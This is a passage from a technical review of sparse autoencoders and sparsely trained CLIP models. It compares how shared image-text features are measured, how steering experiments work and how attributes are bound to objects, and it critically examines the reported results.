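With the penalty and masking, 6,909 of 8,192 latents responded to both images and text in 10,000 COCO pairs, compared with 5,364 for the ordinary SAE. On SigLIP2, the number rose from 3,206 to 6,972 of 12,288, and the number of latents that responded to nothing fell from 5,258 to 1,875.

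In these counts, a latent qualifies as shared if it responds to at least one image and one caption. A latent that responds to 1,000 photographs and a single caption would qualify, although its modality score would be close to 1. This lenient criterion may be why the ordinary SAE already seems to have so many shared latents on COCO.

Zero-shot classification is a more demanding test. Kaushik and colleagues compared the sparse code of each picture directly with the sparse codes of the class texts. The similarity between two reconstructions is

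$$\hat x\cdot\hat y=\sum_{i,j}z_i\,w_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

apart from the offsets, while the similarity between the codes keeps only the products $z_iw_i$. A dictionary in which separate image and text atoms point in similar directions could reconstruct everything well and still fail this test. The table gives accuracy in per cent for SAEs trained on CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Representation | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
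|---|---|---|---|
| TopK codes | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| BatchTopK codes | 65.7 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| Group-sparse codes | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| Group-sparse codes with masking | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

The improvement is good evidence that the shared latents carry meaning. The penalty rewards overlap between matching codes, but overlap alone wouldn't help to tell 100 classes apart, and the SAE wasn't trained on any of these datasets. On ImageNet, however, the codes lose almost half of CLIP's accuracy. Some of that loss must come from the limit of 32 active latents, since accuracy was higher with a limit of 64.

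The method also worked on CLAP, a CLIP-like model for sound and text. Accuracy at recognising musical genres rose from 37.6% with ordinary codes to 70.5% with group-sparse codes, close to the 71.0% with the original embeddings.

Shared atoms may also be easier to name. When Kaushik and colleagues examined a classifier for blonde hair, the atoms that contributed most had names about blonde hair and women, which pointed to a known gender bias in CelebA. The names for the ordinary SAE's atoms were less relevant. The naming rule compares every atom with text embeddings, so it probably works badly for atoms that only activate on images.

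### What the theorem about split dictionaries proves

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a split dictionary can be turned into one with shared atoms if each matching pair has a positive dot product and the split dictionary reconstructs every embedding from at most K atoms with non-negative weights. The new dictionary reconstructs each embedding from at most K + 1 atoms, and the codes of every matching pair overlap.

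The proof replaces one text atom at a time. If the image and the caption have a positive dot product, at least one image atom $d_1$ and one text atom $d_2$ that they use must also have a positive dot product. Suppose it is 0.6. Then

$$d_2=0.6\,d_1+0.8\,e,$$

where e is a direction perpendicular to $d_1$. Adding e to the dictionary makes it possible to write the caption without $d_2$. A caption with a weight of 0.5 on $d_2$ gets 0.3 on $d_1$ and 0.4 on e. The image already uses $d_1$, so the two codes now overlap, and both reconstructions are the same as before.

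The new caption code uses one more atom and has a larger total weight (0.7 instead of 0.5), which helps explain why ordinary SAEs don't find such dictionaries. If the image has a weight of 0.5 on $d_1$, the group-sparse penalty falls slightly, from 1.00 to 0.98.

The theorem shows that shared atoms are compatible with CLIP's embeddings, but it is weak evidence that CLIP represents concepts this way. The construction may add one atom for every training pair, or about three million extra atoms for CC3M, and e doesn't have to stand for anything. It also works equally well for a photograph and an unrelated caption, as long as their dot product is positive.

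### The assumption of equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about shared concepts. If a concept is common to images and texts, they argue, its latent should have the same average energy in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_k^2]$$

Energy here is the average squared weight, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues used the average weight itself.

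Real captions probably violate this assumption. Most outdoor photographs show some sky, but few captions mention it. A latent for "sky" could represent the same concept in both modalities and still have much more energy in images.

In practice, they use a looser rule, counting a latent as bimodal if images supply between 5% and 95% of its energy. A bimodal latent can therefore have up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. They found that the image share of most latents is close to 0%, 50% or 100%, so the exact thresholds made little difference to their results.

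Their aligned SAE is a matching pursuit SAE with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac1b\sum_{n=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_n^{\text{image}},z_n^{\text{text}}\big)$$

The sum runs over the b matching pairs in a batch, and training raises the similarity between their codes. If matching codes are identical, every latent has equal energy in both modalities. But a latent could also have equal energy in both if it responded to dogs in photographs and bicycles in captions, which would not improve the alignment term. The loss therefore imposes a stricter condition than the assumption, and a successful training run doesn't confirm the assumption.

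The alignment term also includes only matched pairs, so a latent that is strongly active on every embedding would satisfy it by making all codes similar, without helping to match images to captions. Such latents appeared when β rose above 0.001. Below 0.0001 the term had almost no effect, and Dhimoïla and colleagues settled on values around 0.0001.

### A test with known atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the method on artificial embeddings with cosine similarities like CLIP's. In one version, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, as the assumption requires, while in the other its image and text directions differed. They compared the learned atoms with the true ones by Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set has to move to become the other. They also measured how similar the activation patterns of matched atoms were.

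| Artificial data | SAE | Distance to true atoms | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Assumption true | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Assumption false | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Assumption false | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

When the assumption was true, the ordinary SAE learned unimodal atoms that weren't in the data, even though it explained at least 99% of the variance. So a dictionary split by modality can be an error of the SAE. Absorption may contribute to this error. Every photograph's embedding contains the image direction, so one atom for "surfing photograph" can replace separate atoms for "surfing" and "photograph".

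When the assumption was false, the alignment term made almost no difference, so it didn't create shared atoms that the data lacked. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only one artificial data set. The aligned SAE also recovered the true activations less well when the assumption held (0.52) than when it was false (0.81), so Dhimoïla and colleagues are generous in calling the result a success when the assumption held.

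### Results on six models

The main experiment used a million image–text pairs from LAION-400M and six models: two sizes each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, plus SigLIP and SigLIP2. Each SAE had eight times as many latents as the embedding had dimensions, with 20 active at a time.

To measure the role of shared atoms, Dhimoïla and colleagues used the bridge scores of Papadimitriou and colleagues, which divide the similarity of matching image-text pairs among pairs of atoms. They divided the total score of all atom pairs with at least one bimodal atom by the total for pairs of unimodal atoms. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal atoms are involved in most of the similarity. The last column converts the aligned SAE's ratio into a share of the total.

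| Model | Ordinary SAE | Aligned SAE | Increase | Share involving bimodal atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 12.9 times | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 2.6 times | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.9 times | 94% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 1.9 times | 94% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 1.6 times | 69% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.1 times | 60% |

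The increase is more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe it as more than tenfold across models. In SigLIP2, pairs of unimodal atoms supply 40% of the alignment between modalities, although they attribute all of it to bimodal atoms in the abstract. The unimodal share is this large even though the ratio counts every pair with at least one bimodal atom toward the bimodal share.

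The ratio also doesn't show how much the bimodal atoms contribute to matching, because the bridge scores it uses include the similarity that an image shares with every caption.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The ordinary SAE in the table is a matching pursuit SAE, which had the lowest ratio of the types tested on CLIP ViT-B/32. A TopK SAE reached 1.98 without an alignment term, and the aligned SAE's ratio was only about twice that. With 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 50 latents active, a BatchTopK SAE scored 2.71 and the aligned SAE scored 2.69. The alignment term clearly improves matching pursuit, but other SAEs can sometimes reach the same ratio without it.

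The alignment term cost little in reconstruction. The largest drop was on CLIP ViT-B/32, where explained variance fell from 86% to 84%.

### Removing the unimodal atoms

If unimodal atoms encode only modality, removing them should close the modality gap without making images and captions harder to match. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the weights of all unimodal atoms to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining atoms.

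Removing the unimodal atoms from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings reduced the distance between the average image and the average text from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's own average also brings the averages together, but it leaves other differences between images and text. After this centring, a classifier that used only an embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image could still tell images from text with 99% accuracy. Removing the unimodal atoms lowered its accuracy to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

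The next table shows how CLIP ViT-B/32's performance changed. Retrieval is the share of images and captions whose correct match ranks first in a group of 256 pairs.

| Task | Original | SAE reconstruction | Unimodal atoms removed | Reconstruction centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, LAION | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Retrieval, COCO | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Zero-shot, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

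Removing the atoms lowered this model's retrieval performance on LAION by 12 percentage points. The other five models lost at most two points, and the average loss across all six was 2.6. On COCO the average loss was 5.2 points, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.7. The abstract's phrase "without harming performance" describes the larger models more accurately than the smaller ones.

All of these losses are measured relative to the SAE's reconstruction, which had already lost much more. Reconstruction alone lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's zero-shot accuracy from 60% to 35%. The shared atoms preserve most of what the SAE kept, but they could be missing a lot of what CLIP uses.

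Dhimoïla and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why the removal should be harmless. Divide an image embedding into content $\gamma_x$ and modality-specific information $\omega_x$, and a caption into $\gamma_y$ and $\omega_y$. If content is perpendicular to modality-specific information, and if the image-specific and text-specific parts are perpendicular to each other, then

$$x\cdot y=\gamma_x\cdot\gamma_y+\omega_x\cdot\omega_y=\gamma_x\cdot\gamma_y .$$

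Removing the ω parts leaves every dot product unchanged, but cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the vectors. Captions with a lot of text-specific information end up with shorter vectors than others, so rescaling the vectors to length 1 can change the ranking even if the assumptions hold exactly.

The atoms themselves also suggest that some unimodal atoms carry information that isn't specific to one modality. Some image-only atoms responded to sports, electronic devices and famous people, all of which captions can mention. Other unimodal atoms did seem modality-specific, such as an image-only atom for badly cropped pictures and a text-only atom for dropping names.

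### From a ruby to a sapphire

Shared atoms could also help people search for a picture by describing how it should differ from another. In an example from Dhimoïla and colleagues, a picture of a ruby combined with the text "is not red but blue" should lead to a sapphire. The usual method adds the whole text embedding to the image embedding, including the text's modality-specific part, so the sum lies outside the region where CLIP places images. Dhimoïla and colleagues add only the bimodal part of the text embedding.

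They tested it on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs with descriptions of how one garment differs from another. An out-of-distribution score measures how well a classifier can distinguish the edited embeddings from those of real target images by their distance to the tenth-nearest image. A score of 0.5 would mean that the classifier does no better than chance.

| Model | Out-of-distribution score, whole text | Out-of-distribution score, bimodal part | Retrieval, whole text | Retrieval, bimodal part |
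|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.787 | 0.798 |

(The appendix gives 0.63 instead of 0.77 for CLIP ViT-B/32.)

The edited embeddings are closer to real images but still distinguishable from them in every model. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the edit starts from a real image and removing part of the text usually makes the change smaller. With no change, the score would be close to 0.5.

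Retrieval is a useful check on this, because a change that was too small would fail to find the target. Retrieval improved in all six models, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, so the removed part of the text was of little use for the search. Subtracting the average caption embedding from the text might have had much the same effect, but Dhimoïla and colleagues don't report that comparison for the edit.

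### Grouping patches instead of pairs

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, try to improve shared latents without matching pairs. They train SAEs on the image-patch and word vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images. They test whether a latent that responds to both modalities means the same thing in each, though not on CLIP itself.

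Liao and colleagues divide each image into regions of neighbouring patches that the model's attention links together. They add one penalty that discourages a latent from responding to several regions and another that encourages the patches in a region to use the same few latents. Both penalties apply only to images, but the team expected cleaner visual concepts to make the latents more consistent with text as well.

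To check this, they had language models summarise what each latent responded to in images and in text, then judge whether the two summaries agreed. The last two columns below show the share of latents with a summary in both modalities multiplied by the share of those whose summaries agreed. All figures are percentages of the latents that the language models could summarise.

| Layer | Both modalities, ordinary | Both modalities, structured | Both and consistent, ordinary | Both and consistent, structured |
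|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 48.2 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 40.4 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that consistency among the latents serving both modalities improved in every layer, for example from 32.7% to 36.6% in layer 10. But far fewer latents served both modalities, so the share of latents that were both shared and consistent fell in three of the four layers. The method may have improved average consistency mainly by turning inconsistent shared latents into image-only ones.

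Even with the new penalties, only about a third of the latents that responded to both images and text had matching summaries. One latent responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". Kaushik and colleagues count how many CLIP latents respond to both images and text, which would include latents like this one.

### Revealed or imposed?

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that pairs of unimodal atoms connect images to texts, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the connection to shared atoms. Both descriptions can be true of the same embeddings. Take the two baseball atoms of Lee, Kwon and colleagues, whose cosine similarity was 0.58. If s is the direction halfway between them and r is perpendicular to s, then

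$$d_{\text{image}}=0.89\,s+0.46\,r,\qquad d_{\text{text}}=0.89\,s-0.46\,r .$$

A dictionary with atoms $d_{\text{image}}$ and $d_{\text{text}}$ represents each embedding with one atom, and this pair of unimodal atoms accounts for all of the similarity of 0.58. A dictionary with a shared atom $s$ and unimodal atoms $r$ and $-r$ reconstructs the embeddings just as well but needs two atoms for each. The shared atom contributes 0.79 to the similarity and the unimodal atoms contribute −0.21, which again gives 0.58. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so the share of the similarity that comes from bimodal atoms is a property of the dictionary, not of CLIP.

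Reconstruction alone is not enough to choose between the two dictionaries. The artificial data support the shared version, since the ordinary SAE split concepts that had a single direction. The classification results of Kaushik and colleagues also suggest that shared atoms are more than a product of the penalty, because the atoms remained useful on new data. That may be enough reason to train for shared atoms if the goal is to search for pictures or edit them with words.

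The evidence is weaker for the claim that such training uncovers the concepts CLIP itself uses. SAEs learn different atoms from different random starts, and Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced their assumption partly because they expected it to make the solutions more stable. On CLIP ViT-B/32, however, the average distance between dictionaries from different starts rose when they added the alignment term, from 0.15 to 0.22, and from 0.26 to 0.32 with the larger dictionaries. If the term guided training towards a fixed set of shared concepts in CLIP, the dictionaries should have become more alike.

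A simple control would be to train the same SAEs on photographs with randomly assigned captions. Any shared atoms that still appeared would have to come from the training method or from what all images and captions have in common. Neither Kaushik et al. nor Dhimoïla et al. report this experiment.

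## Building sparsity into CLIP itself

An SAE is fitted to CLIP's embeddings after CLIP has finished training, so the structure it finds may come from the SAE rather than from CLIP. *Sparse CLIP*, a January 2026 paper presented at ICLR, adds a sparsity constraint to CLIP's own training. The resulting model outputs a sparse code directly, so if one entry of the code responds to both photographs and captions of surfing, that response comes from the model itself.

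### Two changes to the final layer

CLIP's image encoder ends with a matrix multiplication, which in the ViT-L/14 version produces an embedding of 768 numbers. In Sparse CLIP, the final matrix W turns a vector h of 768 numbers into 72 times as many, 55,296 in all, and every negative output becomes zero:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wh)$$

The text encoder produces a code w of the same width, and CLIP's standard loss compares the two. Each entry of a code is called a feature.

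Sparse CLIP uses the encoder half of a ReLU SAE but trains it with a different signal. An SAE needs a reconstruction loss because its code must represent an existing embedding. Sparse CLIP has no earlier embedding to reproduce, so it can be trained on matching images to texts alone.

The contrastive loss produces zeros by itself once the outputs are non-negative, so TopK is unnecessary. Dense vectors such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can have a dot product of zero with every entry active, because the positive and negative products cancel. Without negative values, the dot product is zero only if no feature is active in both vectors. The loss therefore lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs by turning off features they share. Without a fixed K, a crowded picture can still use more features than a plain one.

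The extra width lets the codes overlap less. With 768 features, at most 768 non-negative codes can have no overlap with one another, but a batch in the paper's smaller experiments has about 32,000 pairs.

The wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, but memory is the tighter limit. For 32,000 images, the codes contain about 1.8 billion numbers, compared with 25 million for ordinary embeddings. The largest expansion that fit on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory was 72 times.

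### Contrastive learning as matrix factorisation

The theoretical case for non-negative features comes from Wang and colleagues, who connected contrastive learning to an older technique. Imagine a table with a row for every image and a column for every text, where the entry for image i and text j is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{P(i,j)}{\sqrt{P(i)P(j)}}$$

and P(i, j) is the probability that the two occur as a pair. If we approximate this table with products of codes, the squared error is

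$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij}-\sqrt{P(i)P(j)}\;z_i\cdot w_j\Big)^2=\text{const}-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}[z\cdot w]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(z\cdot w)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss, which falls when matching pairs have large dot products and random pairs have small ones. If the codes can't be negative, minimising this loss amounts to non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by adding parts together, never subtracting them. In earlier work on images of faces, these parts were often recognisable pieces of a face.

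Suppose half of all pairs are about dogs and half are about boats. The error is zero if a dog picture has a dot product of 2 with every dog text (they occur together twice as often as chance predicts) and 0 with every boat text. The codes (1.41, 0) for dogs and (0, 1.41) for boats achieve this. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which also achieve it, but their second entry is active for both topics. Forbidding negative entries rules out the rotated codes.

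Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single encoder, the non-negative solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the features. The proof assumes that every input belongs to one or more hidden classes, that the two halves of a pair are independent once the class is known, that each class has at least one example that belongs to no other class, and that there are enough features for all the classes.

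These assumptions are hard for CLIP to meet. A caption such as "a brown dog on a sofa" depends on the particular picture, not just on the class "dog". Finer classes would help, but their number soon becomes enormous, and few photographs belong to only one. The equivalence also applies to the squared loss above, whereas CLIP uses a different contrastive loss and rescales its codes to length 1. The theorem therefore makes meaningful features plausible in Sparse CLIP but doesn't guarantee them.

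Wang and colleagues' own results on image-only models suggest that the benefit of non-negative training is uneven. They measured how much information each feature carries that the others lack. Non-negative training raised this more than fivefold for the 100 best features, but the average over all features hardly changed.

### Accuracy

Sparse CLIP is trained on data from MetaCLIP, a collection of about 2.2 billion image–text pairs from the web. The smaller experiments used 15 million of these pairs and a ViT-B/32 with 16,384 features. The main results are for two ViT-L/14 models, Sparse and Sparse+. Sparse+ has fewer active features per input and is slightly less accurate.

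*Sparse CLIP* reports that sparse training preserves CLIP's performance. One test connected each image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model, through a small adapter network. After training on 2.5 million questions about images, the combined models had these scores:

| Image encoder | MMMU (general knowledge) | AI2D (diagrams) | TextVQA (text in photos) | POPE (invented objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
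| Dense baseline | 39.6 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| Sparse | 40.8 | 66.4 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Sparse+ | 41.7 | 70.6 | 48.5 | 80.7 |

The sparse encoders are about one point better on average, but they also have more parameters. The paper does not establish whether the extra parameters or the sparsity account for any gains. The adapter's much wider input might also help.

Still, there is no sign of losses as large as those Dhimoïla and colleagues measured when they replaced CLIP's embeddings with an SAE's reconstructions.

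### Features that serve both images and text

Papadimitriou and colleagues had found that most SAE atoms respond to only one modality. With the same measure, Sparse+ turned out to consist mainly of features that respond to both. This follows fairly directly from the loss. The similarity between an image and a text is

$$\cos(z,w)=\frac{\sum_i z_iw_i}{\|z\|\,\|w\|},$$

so a feature contributes only if it is active in both codes. Suppose a photograph has a weight of 0.8 on surfing and 0.6 on an image-only feature, while its caption has 0.8 on surfing and 0.6 on a text-only feature. Their similarity is 0.64. Without the two unimodal features it would be 1. In an SAE, by contrast, an image atom and a text atom can still contribute by pointing in similar directions. (Dictionaries fitted afterwards don't have to split by modality either, as *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse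 autoencoders* showed with a changed loss.)

Most features responded to both images and text after 1% of training, when they were active about ten times as often as at the end. Because each feature keeps its position in the code, one can follow it across checkpoints. One feature responded first to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another began as an image-only feature for a set of sports pictures, narrowed to football and ended with Lionel Messi. Studying an ordinary CLIP this way would require a separate SAE for every checkpoint and some way of matching their latents.

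A feature can respond to both images and text without meaning the same thing in each. One feature that started with eye make-up ended with "conjunctivitis" as its strongest word, but some pictures of make-up still activated it. Someone who named the feature from that word alone would label pictures of eyeliner as a medical condition.

### Is the evidence for interpretability any stronger?

The main score for interpretability is Clarity, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, defined for single units of a network. Take n pictures that activate a unit, and let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be their embeddings in a second model. Clarity is their average similarity:

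$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

It is essentially the monosemanticity score without the weighting by activation, and it shares that score's main weaknesses.

Dreyer and colleagues tested their interpretability measures with more than 218 people and found correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. They used only the pictures with the highest activations, cropped to the relevant part, whereas Sparse CLIP's version includes every picture that activates a feature. Suppose a feature is active on 100 pictures. The top 30 show dogs and have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Clarity, the average similarity between pairs, is 0.6 for the top 30 but only 0.14 for all 100. Including weak activations makes the test stricter, but it also favours models whose features are rarely active, and the resulting scores may not match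 human judgements as closely.

Sparse CLIP beat publicly available SAEs on accuracy, sparsity and Clarity. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) supplied one set of these, general-purpose SAEs trained on ImageNet activations from inside CLIP ViT-B/32. Comparing Sparse CLIP with these SAEs therefore changes the model size, training data and layer as well as the method. Width and sparsity matter too, as they did for the scores in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A fairer comparison would use an SAE with 55,296 latents and the same sparsity as Sparse CLIP, trained on the dense ViT-L/14 baseline.

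The agreement between words and pictures is somewhat better evidence. The words and pictures that activate a feature most strongly go through different encoders, so they could disagree, but for most features they agree. However, the 80,000 pictures were sampled from MetaCLIP, the source of the training data, and contrastive training is designed to make words and pictures agree.

The evidence is of the same kind as for SAEs, but in some respects there is less of it. Rao and colleagues asked people to rate their latents and the names given to them, which *Sparse CLIP* doesn't do. Tests that use human labels and edited pictures, such as those of Klotz and colleagues, would work on its features unchanged.

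Two smaller experiments come closer to comparing the methods on equal terms. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) left a pretrained CLIP unchanged and trained a non-negative contrastive network and a TopK SAE of the same width on its embeddings of about 2.9 million image–text pairs. Both scored higher than CLIP's raw coordinates on a similarity measure based on the top 20 images and texts. The contrastive network was best at keeping visual and textual features distinct, followed by the SAE. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their scores with people.

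The other experiment, in *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), tested the robustness of image-only models. Both non-negative training and adding an SAE after training made classifiers more robust to wrong labels and noisy images. Neither experiment suggests that sparse features must be built in during the original training to be useful.

### Steering a vision-language model

The language model attached to Sparse+ can also be used to test whether the features affect what a system does. Passing the words "dog" and "cat" through the text encoder identifies the strongest features for each. Setting the "dog" features to zero in the image code of a dog and raising the "cat" features makes the language model describe a cat. Suppressing the features for "password" similarly kept that concept out of the description. Because images and text share features, researchers can use a word to find the features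 to change without first naming each feature.

A larger test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, the experimenters suppressed the features of the correct label, boosted those of another label chosen at random, and asked the model to name the main subject. As they changed more features or increased the boost, the answers moved further from the correct label and closer to the new one, but strong boosts to many features often produced abnormally long, broken answers. Changing only one or two features, with the boosted ones set to 2.0, worked best.

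The features changed the output in the predicted direction, which is better evidence than a list of similar pictures, but it doesn't show that sparsity was necessary. With a dense CLIP, one could subtract the text embedding of "dog" from the picture's embedding and add the text embedding of "cat", and a language model trained on dense embeddings might respond similarly.

A wider SAE can also make steering look better than it is. Joseph and colleagues changed SAE features inside CLIP and recorded how its probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. About 1,300 of 12,000 features had a clear effect, and roughly 100 moved all the probability to a single word. SAE features reached about 550 words and the original neurons only about 50, mainly because the SAE had more units. The proportion of steerable units was similar.

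### What retraining buys

In Sparse CLIP, a zero-shot score splits exactly into contributions from the features. If a picture has the code z, and two class texts have the codes w and w′, all scaled to length 1, the first class wins by

$$\sum_i z_i\,(w_i-w'_i).$$

Each term is one feature's contribution, and together the terms account for the whole decision. An SAE's account of the same decision omits the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that part can change the outcome when the decision is close.

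Only the final features are sparse, though. The model calculates all 55,296 of them from the 768 numbers in h, and both h and the layers that produce it are as dense as before. We can see that "cat" was active, but not why. The code may also be far too long to read at a glance, since even with 99% zeros it would have about 550 active features.

The method also doesn't explain existing models. Its features are specific to networks trained with the sparsity constraint, and *Sparse CLIP* acknowledges that they can't be transferred directly to dense CLIP. Anyone who needs to check a search engine or a medical classifier built on an existing CLIP has to either replace the model and repeat their tests, or decompose the embeddings they already have.

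Someone already planning to train a new model has a stronger reason to use Sparse CLIP, since the reported loss in accuracy is small. Before relying on individual features, they should know whether a second training run would produce the same ones. The uniqueness theorem implies that it would if its assumptions hold, but a feature that drifts from goatees to David Beckham suggests that chance plays a part. Settling this would take a second full training run from a different random start, followed by matching the two models' features.

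Sparse training may not make SAEs redundant. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an image-only network trained with the non-negative constraint that still had some features with one meaning and others with several. An SAE trained on those features learned more consistent latents when its loss gave extra weight to reconstructing the ones with a single meaning.

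## Reading combinations: which attribute belongs to which object

To use a sparse code to describe a scene with several objects, a person has to combine the code's entries, whether the code comes from an SAE or from Sparse CLIP. This works only if CLIP combines concepts by adding their directions. Even then, the entries may omit information visible in the picture, such as which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this pairing of attributes with objects "binding".

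### Do embeddings add up?

Bhalla and colleagues tested additivity by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. They embedded the canvas and both pictures, then looked for the two weights that best rebuild the canvas embedding:

$$z_{ab}\approx w_az_a+w_bz_b$$

For text, they joined two captions end to end.

| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine similarity |
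|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 pictures | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The conclusion that a joint embedding is approximately the average of its parts rests mainly on the weights being close to 0.5. The cosine similarity is more informative. A value of 0.76 means that the weighted sum accounts for 0.76², or 58%, of the canvas embedding's squared length, leaving 42% unexplained. For captions, 23% is unexplained.

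Part of the 0.76 comes from a direction that all pictures share. Bhalla and colleagues don't mention centring the embeddings for this test, and their numbers suggest that they didn't. If the weights are the least-squares solution, then

$$\cos^2(\hat z_{ab},z_{ab})=w_a^2+w_b^2+2w_aw_b\,\cos(z_a,z_b).$$

Given the ImageNet figures, the two pictures must have a cosine similarity of about 0.33. Pairs of COCO photographs averaged around 0.3 before centring and zero after, so these embeddings were almost certainly uncentred.

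With a similarity of 0.3 between any two pictures, the summed embeddings of two pictures unrelated to the canvas would have a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its embedding. If the canvas contains as much of the shared direction as an ordinary photograph does, centring would lower the 0.76 to roughly 0.6. The sum would then leave about 60% of the centred canvas embedding's squared length unexplained. Some of that remainder may describe the canvas itself, which is half blank and shows both pictures at a reduced size, but the test still supports only rough additivity.

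It also adds up whole pictures, whereas a sparse code needs additivity within each object. In a factored representation, the vector for a red cube is a sum of separate vectors for its colour and its shape:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=u_0+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}$$

Here $u_0$ is an average that all objects share. Eight colours and three shapes make 24 kinds of object, but a factored representation needs only 11 vectors besides $u_0$. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) credits Trager and colleagues (2023) with showing that CLIP's text encoder has this kind of additive structure.

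### Two scenes with the same sum

Suppose a dictionary has the atoms r for red, b for blue, c for cube and s for sphere. One picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and the other shows a blue cube and a red sphere. If the representation is factored and both objects are equally prominent, the two embeddings are identical:

$$(r+c)+(b+s)=(b+c)+(r+s)$$

The code lists red, blue, cube and sphere both for a red cube with a blue sphere and for a blue cube with a red sphere. A better search for the sparsest code wouldn't show which color belongs to which object, because there is only one vector to decompose.

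The weights could hint at which attribute belongs to which object, but only if one object is more prominent. In the caption test, the first text got a weight of 0.59 and the second 0.47. If the same happened within a caption, red and cube would get larger weights than blue and sphere in "red cube and blue sphere", and a reader could pair the concepts with similar weights. Even then, the pairing would be unreliable because the weights of different atoms aren't on a common scale.

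The dictionary could instead have atoms for whole pairs, such as "red cube" and "blue sphere". The two scenes would then have different codes, but the dictionary would be very large. With 100 attributes and 1,000 objects, it would need 100,000 atoms for pairs, compared with 1,100 for separate attributes and objects. If objects can have two attributes at once, each object has 4,950 possible pairs of attributes, which makes almost five million combinations.

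SpLiCE has 5,000 two-word phrases, so even if every phrase named an attribute and an object, it could cover at most 5% of the 100,000 pairs. Its pruning rule removes the phrases that CLIP represents as almost the sum of the embeddings of their two words. For these phrases, separate words are least able to show which attribute belongs to which object.

An SAE can learn pair atoms if the pairs are common enough. Rare pairs would be harder to learn, since 600,000 embeddings with one pair each would provide only six examples per pair on average. With a vocabulary of single words, like the one in Discover-then-Name, a "red cube" atom would be named "red" or "cube", which would hide the fact that it represents a pair.

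### Swapped captions

CLIP could contain binding information that a list of separate atoms doesn't express. The best-known evidence against this is the finding by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) that CLIP often behaves as if pictures and captions were unordered bags of words. The usual test compares a picture's embedding with those of two captions that contain the same words, but with the attributes swapped in one of them. The caption with the more similar embedding is taken as CLIP's answer.

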